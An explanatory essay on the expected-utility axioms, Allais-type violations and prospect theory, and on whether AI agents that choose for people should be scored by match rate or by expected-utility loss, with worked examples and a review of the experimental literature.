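# How to score AI agents that choose for people who violate the expected-utility axioms

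## What do the expected-utility axioms require, and how do people break them?

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk, where the chooser knows the probability of each possible result but not which one will occur. The idea goes back to 1738, when Daniel Bernoulli argued that a gamble's worth to a person depends on how much she cares about each possible result, and so can differ a good deal from the average payout. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in the 1940s by deriving it from a handful of axioms about preference. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two counterexamples, and experimenters have been finding people who choose in ways the theory rules out ever since.

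The problem becomes practical when an AI system, the delegated agent, chooses for the principal, the person who has to live with the choice. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, studied this relationship in an experiment. Participants chose one gamble from each of 13 pairs, and a language model then chose for them from 13 new pairs. One decision, drawn at random from the model's choices and the participant's own, could set the participant's bonus. Grading the model in such a setting requires knowing what a good choice for the participant would have been.

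Decision theorists call each option a lottery, meaning a list of outcomes with their probabilities, such as an 80% chance of 4,000 and a 20% chance of nothing. An insurance policy is a lottery in this sense, and so is an operation that usually works. The expected value of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of its amounts, which in the first example is 0.80 × 4,000 = 3,200.

### The four axioms and the theorem

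Write L ≽ M when the principal likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M, L ≻ M when she strictly prefers L, and L ∼ M when she is indifferent. Write pL + (1 − p)N for the mixture that yields lottery L with probability p and lottery N otherwise. The axioms are these:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. The principal can always compare.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
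- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, then pL + (1 − p)N ∼ M for some probability p. No outcome is so terrible that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.
- Independence: for any lottery N and any p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, must not reverse the preference between them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some function u, her utility function, assigns a number to each outcome so that

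L ≽ M if and only if Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢu(xᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of outcome xᵢ under L and under M. Each sum is an expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, much like a temperature scale.

The proof also shows how to assign utilities. Let the best outcome be 4,000, with utility 1, and the worst be nothing, with utility 0. An analyst asks the principal what chance of 4,000 she would find exactly as good as 3,000 for sure. Continuity guarantees that there is such a chance. If she answers 85%, then u(3,000) = 0.85, and by independence the analyst can replace 3,000 in any lottery with an 85% chance of 4,000. Doing this for every outcome reduces each lottery to a single chance of 4,000, which is the lottery's expected utility, and the principal prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

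The axioms don't require a principal to maximize expected monetary value. A principal whose utility is the square root of money takes 3,000 for sure (utility 54.8) over an 80% chance of 4,000 (expected utility 50.6), although the gamble pays more on average. The theory fits both cautious and reckless people because the curvature of the utility function u represents how cautious they are.

Expected-utility theory leaves no room for any further attitude to spread once the utilities are fixed. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, illustrate this with two coin flips whose payoffs are in units of utility. One flip wins 10 or loses 1. The other wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected utility of 4.5, so an expected-utility maximiser must be indifferent between them, but Clatterbuck and her co-authors expect nearly everyone to find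 them very different bets. The example is a slightly weaker objection than it looks, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction derives the utilities from the principal's own choices among lotteries, so a principal who dreads the second flip does not have those utilities. She would violate the axioms if she dreaded it while all her other choices fitted those utilities.

Theories of choice come in three kinds, which arguments about the axioms often confuse. A normative theory describes how an ideally rational person would choose. A descriptive theory describes how people actually choose. A prescriptive theory offers advice that real people, or those who choose for them, can follow to choose better. Experiments can refute expected utility as a descriptive theory, but counting violations cannot settle whether the people who break the axioms have made a mistake.

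### The Allais choices

Allais's first example had prizes of 100 and 500 million francs. Later experimenters mostly turned these into dollars:

| Option | Chances |
|---|---|
| A | $1 million for certain |
| B | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| C | 11% chance of $1 million, 89% chance of nothing |
| D | 10% chance of $5 million, 90% chance of nothing |

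A person chooses first between A and B, then between C and D. The popular answers are A and D. Now try to find utilities for them, writing u(0), u(1) and u(5) for nothing, $1 million and $5 million:

A ≻ B means u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

D ≻ C means 0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

The two lines contradict each other whatever the utilities are. The choices violate the independence axiom. In both questions, the riskier option replaces 11 percentage points of probability on $1 million with 10 points on $5 million and 1 point on nothing. The other 89 points are common to both options, and they carry $1 million in the first question and nothing in the second. Economists therefore call the pattern the common-consequence effect.

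The share of people who choose both A and D is often smaller than the majority that textbooks usually report. In John Conlisk's 1989 experiment with the original dollar amounts, 44% of 236 people chose A and D, 7% chose the opposite combination, B and C, and about half made choices consistent with the theory.

### The 3,000/4,000 pair

Allais's second example scales probabilities down. Its best-known version, which uses easier numbers, is from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 paper *Prospect Theory*. In the first question, a person chooses between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000. The second question divides both probabilities by four, so she chooses between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. Kahneman and Tversky found that 80% of their respondents took the sure 3,000 and 65% took the 20% chance of 4,000. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) quote these figures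 in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% of them chose the more popular option both times. Nobody can recover the exact share because the raw data are lost, as Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) note in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*.

Independence forbids those answers because the second question is the first one mixed with a 75% chance of nothing. The second question can be played as a game in two rounds. In the first round, there is a 75% chance that the game ends with nothing. If it continues, the principal gets whichever option she picked beforehand, either 3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000. Her overall chance is therefore 25% for the 3,000 or 0.25 × 0.80 = 20% for the 4,000. Under independence, a principal who prefers the sure 3,000 in the first question must also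 prefer the 25% chance of 3,000 in the second.

If u(0) = 0, choosing a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000 requires u(4,000) to be less than 1.25 times u(3,000). Choosing a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000 requires it to be more than 1.25 times u(3,000), so no utility function allows both choices. Economists call this pattern the common-ratio effect because the second question multiplies every winning probability in the first by the same factor, here 0.25.

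Each choice is consistent with the axiom on its own, since somebody who takes the sure 3,000 may just be cautious and somebody who takes the 20% chance may want the higher average (800 against 750). A person violates the axiom only by making both choices, so an observer who considers each choice separately will never detect a violation.

### Prospect theory

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky devised to describe such choices, departs from expected utility in two ways. People value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of final wealth. They also weight outcomes by a distorted version of the probabilities. In the 1992 revision, *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman gave both parts a formula and estimated the parameters from experimental choices. With their median estimates the value of a gain or loss x is

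v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses.

The factor 2.25 is loss aversion: a loss counts for more than twice as much as an equal gain. The probability weight for gains is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61,

and losses take the same formula with γ = 0.69. Probability weighting of this shape makes small chances loom large and makes moderate and high chances count for less than they should. A 1% chance gets a weight of about 0.06 and a 99% chance a weight of about 0.91. Loss aversion and weighting together imply that a person facing an even chance of losing 100 wants a possible gain of roughly 270 before she accepts the bet.

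The 3,000/4,000 pair has no losses, so only the curvature of v and the probability weights matter. The value of 4,000 is (4,000/3,000)^0.88 ≈ 1.29 times the value of 3,000, and the weights for probabilities of 0.80, 0.25 and 0.20 are about 0.61, 0.29 and 0.26. The table sets the value of 3,000 to 1 and also lists each option's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the person values as much as the lottery.

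| Option | Expected value | Prospect-theory value | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for sure | 3,000 | 1.00 | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 3,200 | 0.78 | about 2,270 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 750 | 0.29 | about 740 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 800 | 0.34 | about 870 |

The theory predicts that people choose the sure 3,000 in the first question and the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second, as Kahneman and Tversky observed. This is mostly because dropping from 100% to 80% cuts the decision weight by 39%, whereas the same proportional drop from 25% to 20% cuts it by only about 10%. Under expected utility, the two choices are inconsistent because the value of 4,000 divided by the value of 3,000 would have to be both below and above 1.25. With these weights, that ratio only has to lie between about 1.11 and 1.65, and the theory puts it at 1.29.

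The same parameters fail to predict the popular choices in Allais's own example. The 1992 version weights the best outcome in option B by w(0.10) and the middle outcome by w(0.99) − w(0.10). Since $5 million has about 4.1 times the value of $1 million, B is worth about 1.5 times the certain million, and the theory predicts that people choose B and D, which is consistent with expected utility. To produce the popular answers with these weights, $5 million would have to be worth between 1.05 and 1.47 times as much as $1 million, which requires a far more sharply curved value function than the 1992 median. Prospect theory can accommodate the Allais choices, but a single set of parameters estimated at modest stakes does not carry over to millions. For that reason alone, a delegated agent with one standard set of prospect-theory parameters would mispredict many principals' choices.

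### How common the violations are

In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Ruggeri and colleagues reran Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 questions with 4,098 participants in 19 countries and 13 languages. They reported that 94% of the items replicated, though the effects were somewhat weaker. This is good evidence that the original answers were not specific to their time or place, but much weaker evidence about other questions, since the team deliberately kept the old ones and changed only the currency.

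Two reanalyses cover a wider range of published experiments. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) examines the common-consequence effect, and a second study by Blavatskyy and colleagues examines the common-ratio effect, using 14,909 pairs of choices. For each experimental design, both test whether the usual violation is more common than the reverse violation, in which people take the gamble in the first question and the safer option in the second.

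| Effect | Designs | Usual pattern | No systematic effect | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common consequence (Allais) | 81 | 38 (46.9%) | 27 (33.3%) | 16 (19.8%) |
| Common ratio | 143 | 85 (59.4%) | 43 (30.1%) | 15 (10.5%) |

The reverse pattern also violates independence, and in some experiments it is more common than the usual one. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko list 83 experiments in a manuscript version of the Allais study. In one, designed by Baillon and co-authors, 56% of 155 people chose B and C, and only 3% chose A and D. In Allais's option B, the chance of $5 million is ten times the chance of nothing. Experiments like Baillon's make those two chances equal or nearly so, and the reverse pattern then tends to be more common.

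How choices are presented also affects how often people break the axioms. When Conlisk put the Allais choices to 212 people in three steps, with the same prizes, the share choosing A and D fell from 44% to 11%, below the 17% who chose B and C. Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that replacing a multi-stage format with a plain list of probabilities raises the chance of the usual common-ratio violation by 21 percentage points. So the two-round game that makes the logic of the 3,000/4,000 pair easy to see also makes people less likely to break the axiom. Lowering the common ratio makes the violation more likely, by about 5 percentage points for each cut of 0.1.

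The evidence from choices with real money at stake is limited. In the Allais experiments, people are about 10 percentage points more likely to show the usual violation when payoffs are hypothetical, other things equal. Huck and Müller's laboratory sessions are the extreme case, with only 6 of 74 students violating the theory in either direction when payoffs were small but real. In their sample of the Dutch public, about a quarter did so with similar payoffs. Groes and co-authors offered a top prize worth about $1,700, which is large for this literature. In their experiment, 23% of people showed the usual pattern and 13% the reverse when the money was real, compared with 31% and 7% when it was imaginary.

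Larger real payoffs go with more violations in the Allais reanalysis but fewer in the common-ratio reanalysis, although the common-ratio estimate is no longer statistically significant once the analysts allow for correlated errors within countries. The median top prize in the common-ratio experiments with real money was $34, so neither result comes from stakes close to those of a pension or a house.

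Researchers also disagree about how much of the common-ratio effect is noise. Suppose a principal obeys the axioms but sometimes slips, and picks the sure 3,000 in 80% of her choices. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so slips of the same size flip her choice more often. If her errors are normally distributed, she would pick the 25% chance of 3,000 only about 58% of the time. A group of such people would appear to show a common-ratio effect even though none of their preferences violate the axioms.

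McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, press this point and propose asking people for amounts instead of choices. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) gives an example in which a person names the sum for which a 40% chance of winning it is worth exactly as much to them as a 20% chance of winning 30. Errors can average out in stated amounts but not in choices. The 2024 study, with 900 participants, found no systematic common-ratio preference.

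Echenique and Tserenjigmid dispute the remedy, showing that stated amounts have their own bias because errors in utility do not average out after conversion into money unless the person is exactly risk-neutral. They prefer a stricter test on choices, which counts a violation only when more than half of people take the sure thing in the first question and fewer than half take the safer option in the second. The slips described above can lower the share choosing the safer option from 80% to 58%, but never below 50%, so they cannot explain the fall from 80% to 35% among Kahneman and Tversky's respondents. By this test, 41% of the 143 common-ratio designs show the usual effect and 7% show the reverse.

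The stricter test can reject expected utility even when everyone's underlying preferences obey the axioms, because a group can mix people with different preferences. Suppose two thirds of people prefer the safer option in both questions but pick at random in the second, and one third always gamble. Safe choices then fall from 67% to 33%, though nobody's preferences violate the axioms. Echenique and Tserenjigmid concede that noise can explain such numbers, but reply that anyone who accepts that much noise will almost never detect a violation. In their 10,000 simulated data sets from people who follow prospect theory, the permissive standard rejected expected utility in 3 and the stricter test in 9,727. Their side of the argument looks stronger for the classic questions, because only rather contrived noise would produce a fall from 80% to 35%.

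Much of the remaining disagreement comes from which probabilities experimenters tested. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, report that a third of the 143 common-ratio designs use exactly the probabilities of the 3,000/4,000 pair, and that 42% of the Allais designs use Allais's own. At those probabilities, the usual violation is more common than the reverse by 30 percentage points for the common-ratio effect and 17 for the Allais effect. At other probabilities, the common-ratio gap shrinks to 19 points, and the usual Allais violation is 3 points less common than the reverse.

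They then ran an experiment with 2,102 people and 20 combinations of probabilities, many of them new to the literature, and measured both stated amounts and choices. Both effects appeared near the classic settings. The common-ratio effect faded as the scaling factor rose towards 1, and the Allais effect reversed as the chance of the top prize fell. Across much of the range, a modest common-ratio effect accompanied a pronounced reverse Allais effect. None of the leading alternatives to expected utility predicts this combination. Choices and stated amounts showed the same pattern on average, which somewhat weakens the complaint about valuations.

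Violations are scarce when the questions don't use the classic numbers, and Echenique and Tserenjigmid help explain why. They calculated how a person who follows prospect theory exactly would answer 3,645 versions of the common-ratio questions. She would reverse her preference in 383 of them (10.5%), and in all 383 the sure amount was within 20% of the gamble's expected value, because distorted probabilities do not change the choice when one option is clearly better.

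People also differ a great deal. McGranaghan and colleagues sorted individual responses into 27 possible patterns, and the most common one accounted for only 15% of observations. It combined the common-ratio effect, the reverse Allais effect and a taste for mixing gambles with sure things. They attribute about half of the variation in stated amounts to lasting differences in preference and the rest to noise. A delegated agent that assumed every principal commits the textbook violations would be wrong about most principals over most of this range.

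## When do the two standards disagree about the same choice?

The own-choice standard grades a delegated agent by how often it chooses what the principal chooses. The expected-utility standard grades it by how far its choices fall short of the best available ones in expected utility, given some utility function for the principal. We need a formula for each standard to compare them on particular choices.

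### The two scores

Suppose the principal and the agent face the same n decisions. The match rate is the share in which they choose alike:

match rate = (number of decisions in which the agent's choice equals the principal's) / n.

Ellis and Huang use this score. In their experiment, one model had a participant's past choices, and another had only a prompt she wrote describing her preferences. They scored both models' choices against her own choices from the new pairs. A match rate is only as reliable as the choices it is measured against, so they took care to keep participants from choosing in line with their prompts just to make the model look accurate.

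The expected-utility loss requires a utility function u, which fixes the certainty equivalent of every lottery. For each decision,

loss = (certainty equivalent of the best option) − (certainty equivalent of the option the agent chose).

The loss is zero when the agent picks the best option and positive otherwise. Measuring it in money avoids the arbitrary unit of utility, because doubling every utility leaves certainty equivalents unchanged. A loss of 200 means the agent's choice is worth 200 less to the principal, in sure money, than the best option.

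The match rate gives every decision the same weight. Suppose a principal's utility is linear in money, so she cares only about the average payout. In nine decisions she can have 49 for sure or a 50% chance of 100, and in a tenth she can have 10,000 for sure or a 50% chance of 100,000. She gambles every time. An agent that takes the sure 49 nine times but gambles on the tenth decision has a match rate of 10% and a total loss of 9. If it instead gambles on the first nine and takes the sure 10,000, its match rate rises to 90%, but its loss rises to 40,000.

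The same problem came up in *The Confidence Game* (2026), which studies AI agents that report to a user, who may then delegate to them. One way to score how well an agent predicts the user's response is to count a guess as a hit if it falls within 0.10 of the true response. On one set of questions, agents were right 66.7% of the time by this measure. Repeating the single best guess in every situation would have been right 73.0% of the time, though the gap was within sampling error. The study relies on a payoff measure instead, because a hit rate gives a miss that doesn't affect the payoff the same weight as a decisive one.

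### Where the scores agree

Some options, which decision theorists call dominated, are worse whatever the principal's attitude to risk. For example, a 20% chance of 4,000 is worse than a 25% chance of 4,000 under every utility function that ranks more money above less. As long as the principal avoids the dominated option, an agent that picks it scores badly on both standards, and the evaluator doesn't need to know how cautious she is.

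The scores also agree about perfect agents when the principal satisfies the axioms. If all her choices maximise expected utility for some u, and the evaluator computes losses with that same u, then an agent that copies her has a match rate of 100% and no loss, and an agent with no loss can differ from her only where two options tie. The scores can still disagree about imperfect agents. The principal with the nine small decisions and one big one was consistent, and the two scores ranked her agents in opposite orders. The scores can disagree even about an agent that copies the principal if the evaluator has the wrong utility function. A principal with square-root utility takes 3,000 for sure over an 80% chance of 4,000, and an evaluator who assumes linear utility will assign a loss of 200 to an agent that makes the same choice.

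An agent that knows more than the principal can also have a low match rate and still serve her well. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of delegation by the principal's own expected utility. One of its examples is a bet on rain, which the principal thinks is 50% likely. The agent's estimate will be either 60% or 40%, and she believes both figures are far too close to 50%. If it reports 60%, she is sure it will rain, and if it reports 40%, she is sure it won't.

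Suppose a ticket costs 0.45 and pays 1 if it rains. Choosing alone, she buys it, for an expected gain of 0.05. The agent buys only when its estimate of the chance of rain is 60%, which gives her an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275. By her own standard, she does more than five times better by delegating, even though the agent makes the choice she would have made only half the time.

Delegating one kind of bet is much easier to justify than delegating everything. Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that a principal can prefer to delegate every possible decision only if the agent ranks options as she would after learning the agent's beliefs and values.

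### Three agents and the 3,000/4,000 pair

Everyone knows the probabilities in the 3,000/4,000 pair, so the agent has no such advantage and any disagreement comes from attitudes to risk. The pair's first question is the sure-thing question, and its second, which divides both probabilities by four, is the scaled-down question. The principal makes the popular choices, taking the sure 3,000 in the first and the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second.

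Three agents choose for her. The first maximises expected value, so its utility is linear in money. The second has utility equal to the square root of money, which makes it risk-averse enough to choose the safer option both times. The third copies her choices. The table gives each agent's total loss under both utility functions.

| Agent | Sure-thing question | Scaled-down question | Match rate | Loss, linear utility | Loss, square-root utility |
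|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-value maximiser | 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 50% | 0 | 467.5 |
| Risk-averse maximiser | 3,000 for sure | 25% chance of 3,000 | 50% | 250 | 0 |
| Copier | 3,000 for sure | 20% chance of 4,000 | 100% | 200 | 27.5 |

The linear column uses expected values, so choosing the safer option costs 3,200 − 3,000 = 200 in the sure-thing question and 800 − 750 = 50 in the scaled-down one. With square-root utility, the 80% chance of 4,000 has a certainty equivalent of 2,560, so choosing it over the sure 3,000 costs 440. In the scaled-down question, the certainty equivalents are 187.5 for the safer option and 160 for the riskier one, so choosing the riskier one costs 27.5.

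The 50% match rates don't depend on these particular utility functions. With u(0) = 0, an expected-utility maximiser chooses the gamble on 4,000 in both questions if u(4,000) is more than 1.25 times u(3,000), and the 3,000 option in both if it is less. The principal chooses each once, so any such agent matches her in exactly one of the two questions. For the same reason, the copier makes exactly one mistake under every utility function that ranks the options strictly. The mistake is taking the sure 3,000 under linear utility, and taking the 20% chance of 4,000 under square-root utility.

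If u(4,000) is exactly 1.25 times u(3,000), the options tie in both questions and no agent can lose anything. This happens when utility is money raised to the power of about 0.776. An evaluator can make the copier's loss as small as she likes by picking a power close enough to that value.

A fourth agent always chooses the opposite of what the principal does, gambling on the 80% chance and then taking the 25% chance of 3,000. Its match rate is zero, but its loss under linear utility is only 50, a quarter of the copier's. Under square-root utility its loss is 440, sixteen times the copier's. Under expected-utility scoring, an agent that never matches the principal can therefore rank above or below one that always does, depending on the utility function.

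### Which choice should change?

The principal's two choices together violate the independence axiom. She can restore consistency by changing either one, taking the 25% chance of 3,000 in the scaled-down question or the 80% chance of 4,000 in the sure-thing question. The axioms don't determine which choice she should change, because they are conditions on how her preferences fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry similarly describes normative decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which values and preferences are appropriate.

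Scoring the agent by expected utility therefore requires somebody to supply the utility function, which determines which of the principal's choices was wrong. Without one, an evaluator can check only that the agent avoids dominated options and makes choices that are consistent with each other. The expected-value maximiser and the risk-averse maximiser both pass these checks, and so would an agent that knew nothing about the principal and applied the same utility function to everybody.

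Herrmann and colleagues' account of delegation has this gap when applied to her. They assume that both the principal and the agent maximise expected utility. They concede that this rarely holds in practice, but defend it as a normative benchmark from which people can adjust for their own limitations. That defence is reasonable for a principal whose utilities are known and who sometimes makes mistakes. But the principal who makes the popular choices has at least two candidate benchmarks, and they rank the options in opposite order in both questions. Estimating a utility function from choices like hers is a separate problem.

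### Small bets and large bets

The same difficulty appears without an Allais-style question when a principal is cautious about small sums and sensible about large ones. Suppose she would turn down an even chance of gaining $11 or losing $10 at any level of wealth. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that, if she maximises the expected utility of her wealth and is never risk-seeking, this mild caution has absurd consequences. *Rabin's calibration theorem revisited* (Balter, Chau and Schweizer, 2022) gives a shorter proof with tighter numbers.

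Refusing the bet means the next $11 would add no more utility than losing her last $10 would remove. If an extra dollar is never worth more than the one before, her last $10 are worth at most 10/11 as much as her last $11, so the next $11 are also worth at most 10/11 as much as her last $11. She would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, so every $11 step up is worth at most 10/11 as much as the step below it.

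Let r be the utility of the next $11. Adding up all the steps above her, any gain, however large, is worth at most

r(1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11r.

Going down, each $11 step costs at least 1.1 times as much utility as the step above, so losing eight of them ($88) costs at least

r(1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁸) ≈ 12.6r.

She must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $88 or winning any sum at all.

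The argument holds even if she refuses the small bet only up to a certain level of wealth. In another of Balter and colleagues' calculations, a person with $290,000 would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any wealth up to $300,000. To be consistent, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining about $2.4 million.

A principal who refuses the $100 bet across that range but accepts the $2.4 million bet therefore has no such utility function. An evaluator who fits u to her small refusals will mark an agent down for accepting the large bet. One who fits a nearly straight u to the large bet will count each small refusal as a loss of close to $5, or about $500 for a hundred of them. In the abstract of her talk *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma makes the general point that people often have inconsistent attitudes to small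 and large gambles, which are irrational under expected-utility theory, but that the theory doesn't determine which attitudes need adjusting.

Hardly anyone would advise her to turn down the $2.4 million bet, so it seems obvious which choice should change. That judgement is probably right, but it is about this particular bet and doesn't follow from the axioms. No option in the 3,000/4,000 pair is comparably absurd, so a similar judgement can't settle which choice should change there.

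In a standard reply to Rabin, reported in Schechter's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2006), Cox and Sadiraj trace the problem to applying utility to total wealth, and argue that a utility function over income (the gains and losses themselves) avoids it. If utility applies to changes from the principal's current position, refusing the small bet at many levels of wealth shows only the shape of the curve near zero. The curve can bend sharply there, as it does under prospect theory's loss aversion, and stay fairly straight further out. The principal's refusals then no longer have absurd implications, but the evaluator has to decide whether u applies to wealth or to income, as well as what shape it has. The axioms don't settle either question, because they apply to whatever the analyst counts as an outcome.

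### What does utility measure?

Expected utility allows for risk aversion about money, but expected value does not. An evaluator who scores an agent by average payout is therefore treating the principal's utility as linear in money, usually without asking her.

Correcting for the diminishing value of money doesn't settle what the utility numbers mean. Thoma's full paper, *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, distinguishes two readings. On the formal reading, utility is whatever numbers represent a person's preferences, provided those preferences satisfy the axioms. A curved utility function then shows only that the person avoids risk, for whatever reason. On the substantive reading, utility measures how much the person values an outcome or how far it satisfies their goals, and this exists independently of their choices among gambles.

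The substantive reading rules out a kind of caution that the formal reading allows. In one of Thoma's cases, an automated rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it is certain to save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Suppose every life is equally valuable, so saving three is three times as good as saving one. If utility measures that value, the centre must try to save the three, because the expected value is 1.5 rather than 1. The same holds even if the chance of success falls to 34%, because 0.34 × 3 = 1.02.

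Thoma thinks many people with time to deliberate would save the one for certain, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. On the formal reading, they can do so and still maximise expected utility, even if they believe that all lives count equally. If the chance of saving three is 50%, they only need to value saving three at less than twice the utility of saving one. If it is 34%, the limit is about 2.94 times. Thoma calls this pure risk aversion, meaning caution that remains after accounting for how much each outcome is worth.

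The preference for caution is harder to share in another of Thoma's cases. A self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. Staying in lane has the higher expected number of deaths (0.003 against 0.002). Someone would have to be very cautious to prefer it, counting two deaths as more than three times as bad as one.

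Thoma argues that designers of artificial agents mostly adopt the substantive reading without acknowledging it. They write an objective function that states the system's goals and how to trade them off, and program or train the system to maximise the function's expected value. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook likewise defines a rational agent as one that selects the action expected to maximise its performance measure. Such a system is risk-neutral about the objective, however carefully the designers wrote it.

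An evaluation can rest on the same assumption. Suppose an agent chooses a patient's treatments, and the evaluator scores it by expected years of healthy life. If the agent chooses ten certain years over a 50% chance of 21, it loses points because the gamble averages 10.5. But the patient might value every year equally and still prefer the certain ten.

Each reading makes it hard to score the principal who takes the sure 3,000 and then the 20% chance of 4,000. On the formal reading, no utility function represents her preferences, so nobody can compute an expected-utility loss for her until she or someone else revises one of her choices.

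On the substantive reading, one of her choices can be a mistake. If 4,000 serves her goals more than 1.25 times as well as 3,000 does, her mistake was taking the sure 3,000, and if it serves them less than 1.25 times as well, her mistake was taking the 20% chance. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't support that verdict, because its utility function need not measure how well outcomes serve a person's goals. An evaluator who uses the substantive score therefore needs a separate argument that people ought to be risk-neutral about achieving their goals, and Thoma's rescue case is a good reason to doubt that they should be.

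## Why score the agent by expected utility?

An evaluator who scores by expected utility will sometimes mark an agent down for doing what the principal would have done. To justify that, the evaluator needs a reason to think the principal's choice was worse than the one expected utility recommends. Defenders of expected utility offer four reasons. The axioms may be compelling in themselves, and people who violate them may end up paying for nothing. A delegate may also owe the principal better judgment than the principal's own, and an agent that copies a known bias may be easy for others to manipulate.

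### Are the axioms compelling in themselves?

The simplest argument has two premises. The first is that rational preferences satisfy the four axioms, and the second is that an agent should choose for the principal as she would choose if her preferences were rational. If both are true, then by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem the agent should maximise the expected value of some utility function, so an evaluator should score it by expected utility.

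Most of the doubt is about independence. A forum post, *On The Independence Axiom*, compares it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers eventually learned to do without. Independence makes preferences linear in probability, so raising the chance of 4,000 from 20% to 21% must be worth as much as raising it from 99% to 100%. A principal who rejects the axiom can still rank every lottery and choose consistently from her ranking.

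The usual defence of expected utility is that only one branch of a lottery happens. Someone may like butter more when she also has bread, because she eats them together. But in the two-round version of the 3,000/4,000 pair, if the 75% chance of nothing comes up, she gets neither the 3,000 nor the 4,000, so it is hard to see why that chance should affect which of them she prefers.

A principal can answer that getting nothing feels worse after she has turned down a sure 3,000. Let u(3,000) = 1, u(4,000) = 1.3 and u(0) = 0, and suppose that getting nothing with regret has a utility of −0.3. The 80% gamble is then worth 0.8 × 1.3 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.98, so she should take the sure 3,000. The scaled-down question offers no sure thing to regret, so the 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.26 and the 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 0.25. Both popular choices therefore maximise expected utility.

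If people could redescribe outcomes without limit, any set of choices could satisfy the axioms. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) therefore treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. Someone must still judge whether it is rational to mind the regret. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introduction to expected utility written partly with advanced AI in mind, accepts that feelings about certainty can be worth something but questions whether a minute of comfort should decide a choice over millions.

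That seems right for millions and less obvious for 3,000. Either way, an evaluator has to decide whether regret is part of the outcome before she can say that the principal broke an axiom. How many people accept independence once someone explains it to them is a separate, empirical question.

### Paying for something she could have kept

Intuitions about independence won't move anyone who lacks them, so many defenders argue from what happens to people who violate it:

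1. A principal who violates the axioms would, in some situation that she fully understands in advance, pay for something she could have kept for free.
2. Rational preferences would never lead her to do that.
3. An agent should not act on irrational preferences.
4. So the agent should choose like someone who satisfies the axioms, which means maximising expected utility.

Philosophers call such a situation a money pump. The clearest example involves someone who violates transitivity by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If she starts with A, she will pay a little to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and end up with what she had at the start, minus the fees.

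The two-round version of the 3,000/4,000 pair becomes a money pump if the principal can change her pick for a fee. Suppose a switch sets which option she gets if the game continues past the first round. It starts at the sure 3,000, so before the first round she holds a 25% chance of 3,000. She prefers a 20% chance of 4,000, so she pays 10 to move the switch. If the game continues, she now prefers the sure 3,000, so she pays another 10 to move it back.

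| First round | Result if she never touches the switch | Result if she pays for both moves |
|---|---|---|
| Game ends (75%) | 0 | −10 |
| Game continues (25%) | 3,000 | 2,980 |

She does worse in both cases. Arbital's version of the story has a penny fee for each move and larger prizes. The fees needn't be tiny. With the 1992 prospect-theory parameters, the two options' certainty equivalents differ by about 130 before the first round and by about 730 when she reaches the second.

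This version works only on a principal who doesn't look ahead. If she predicts she will want the sure 3,000 on arrival, she knows the first fee would buy her nothing, and she keeps her money. Gustafsson agrees that a convincing money pump must work on someone who sees the whole set-up in advance, and he describes one that does.

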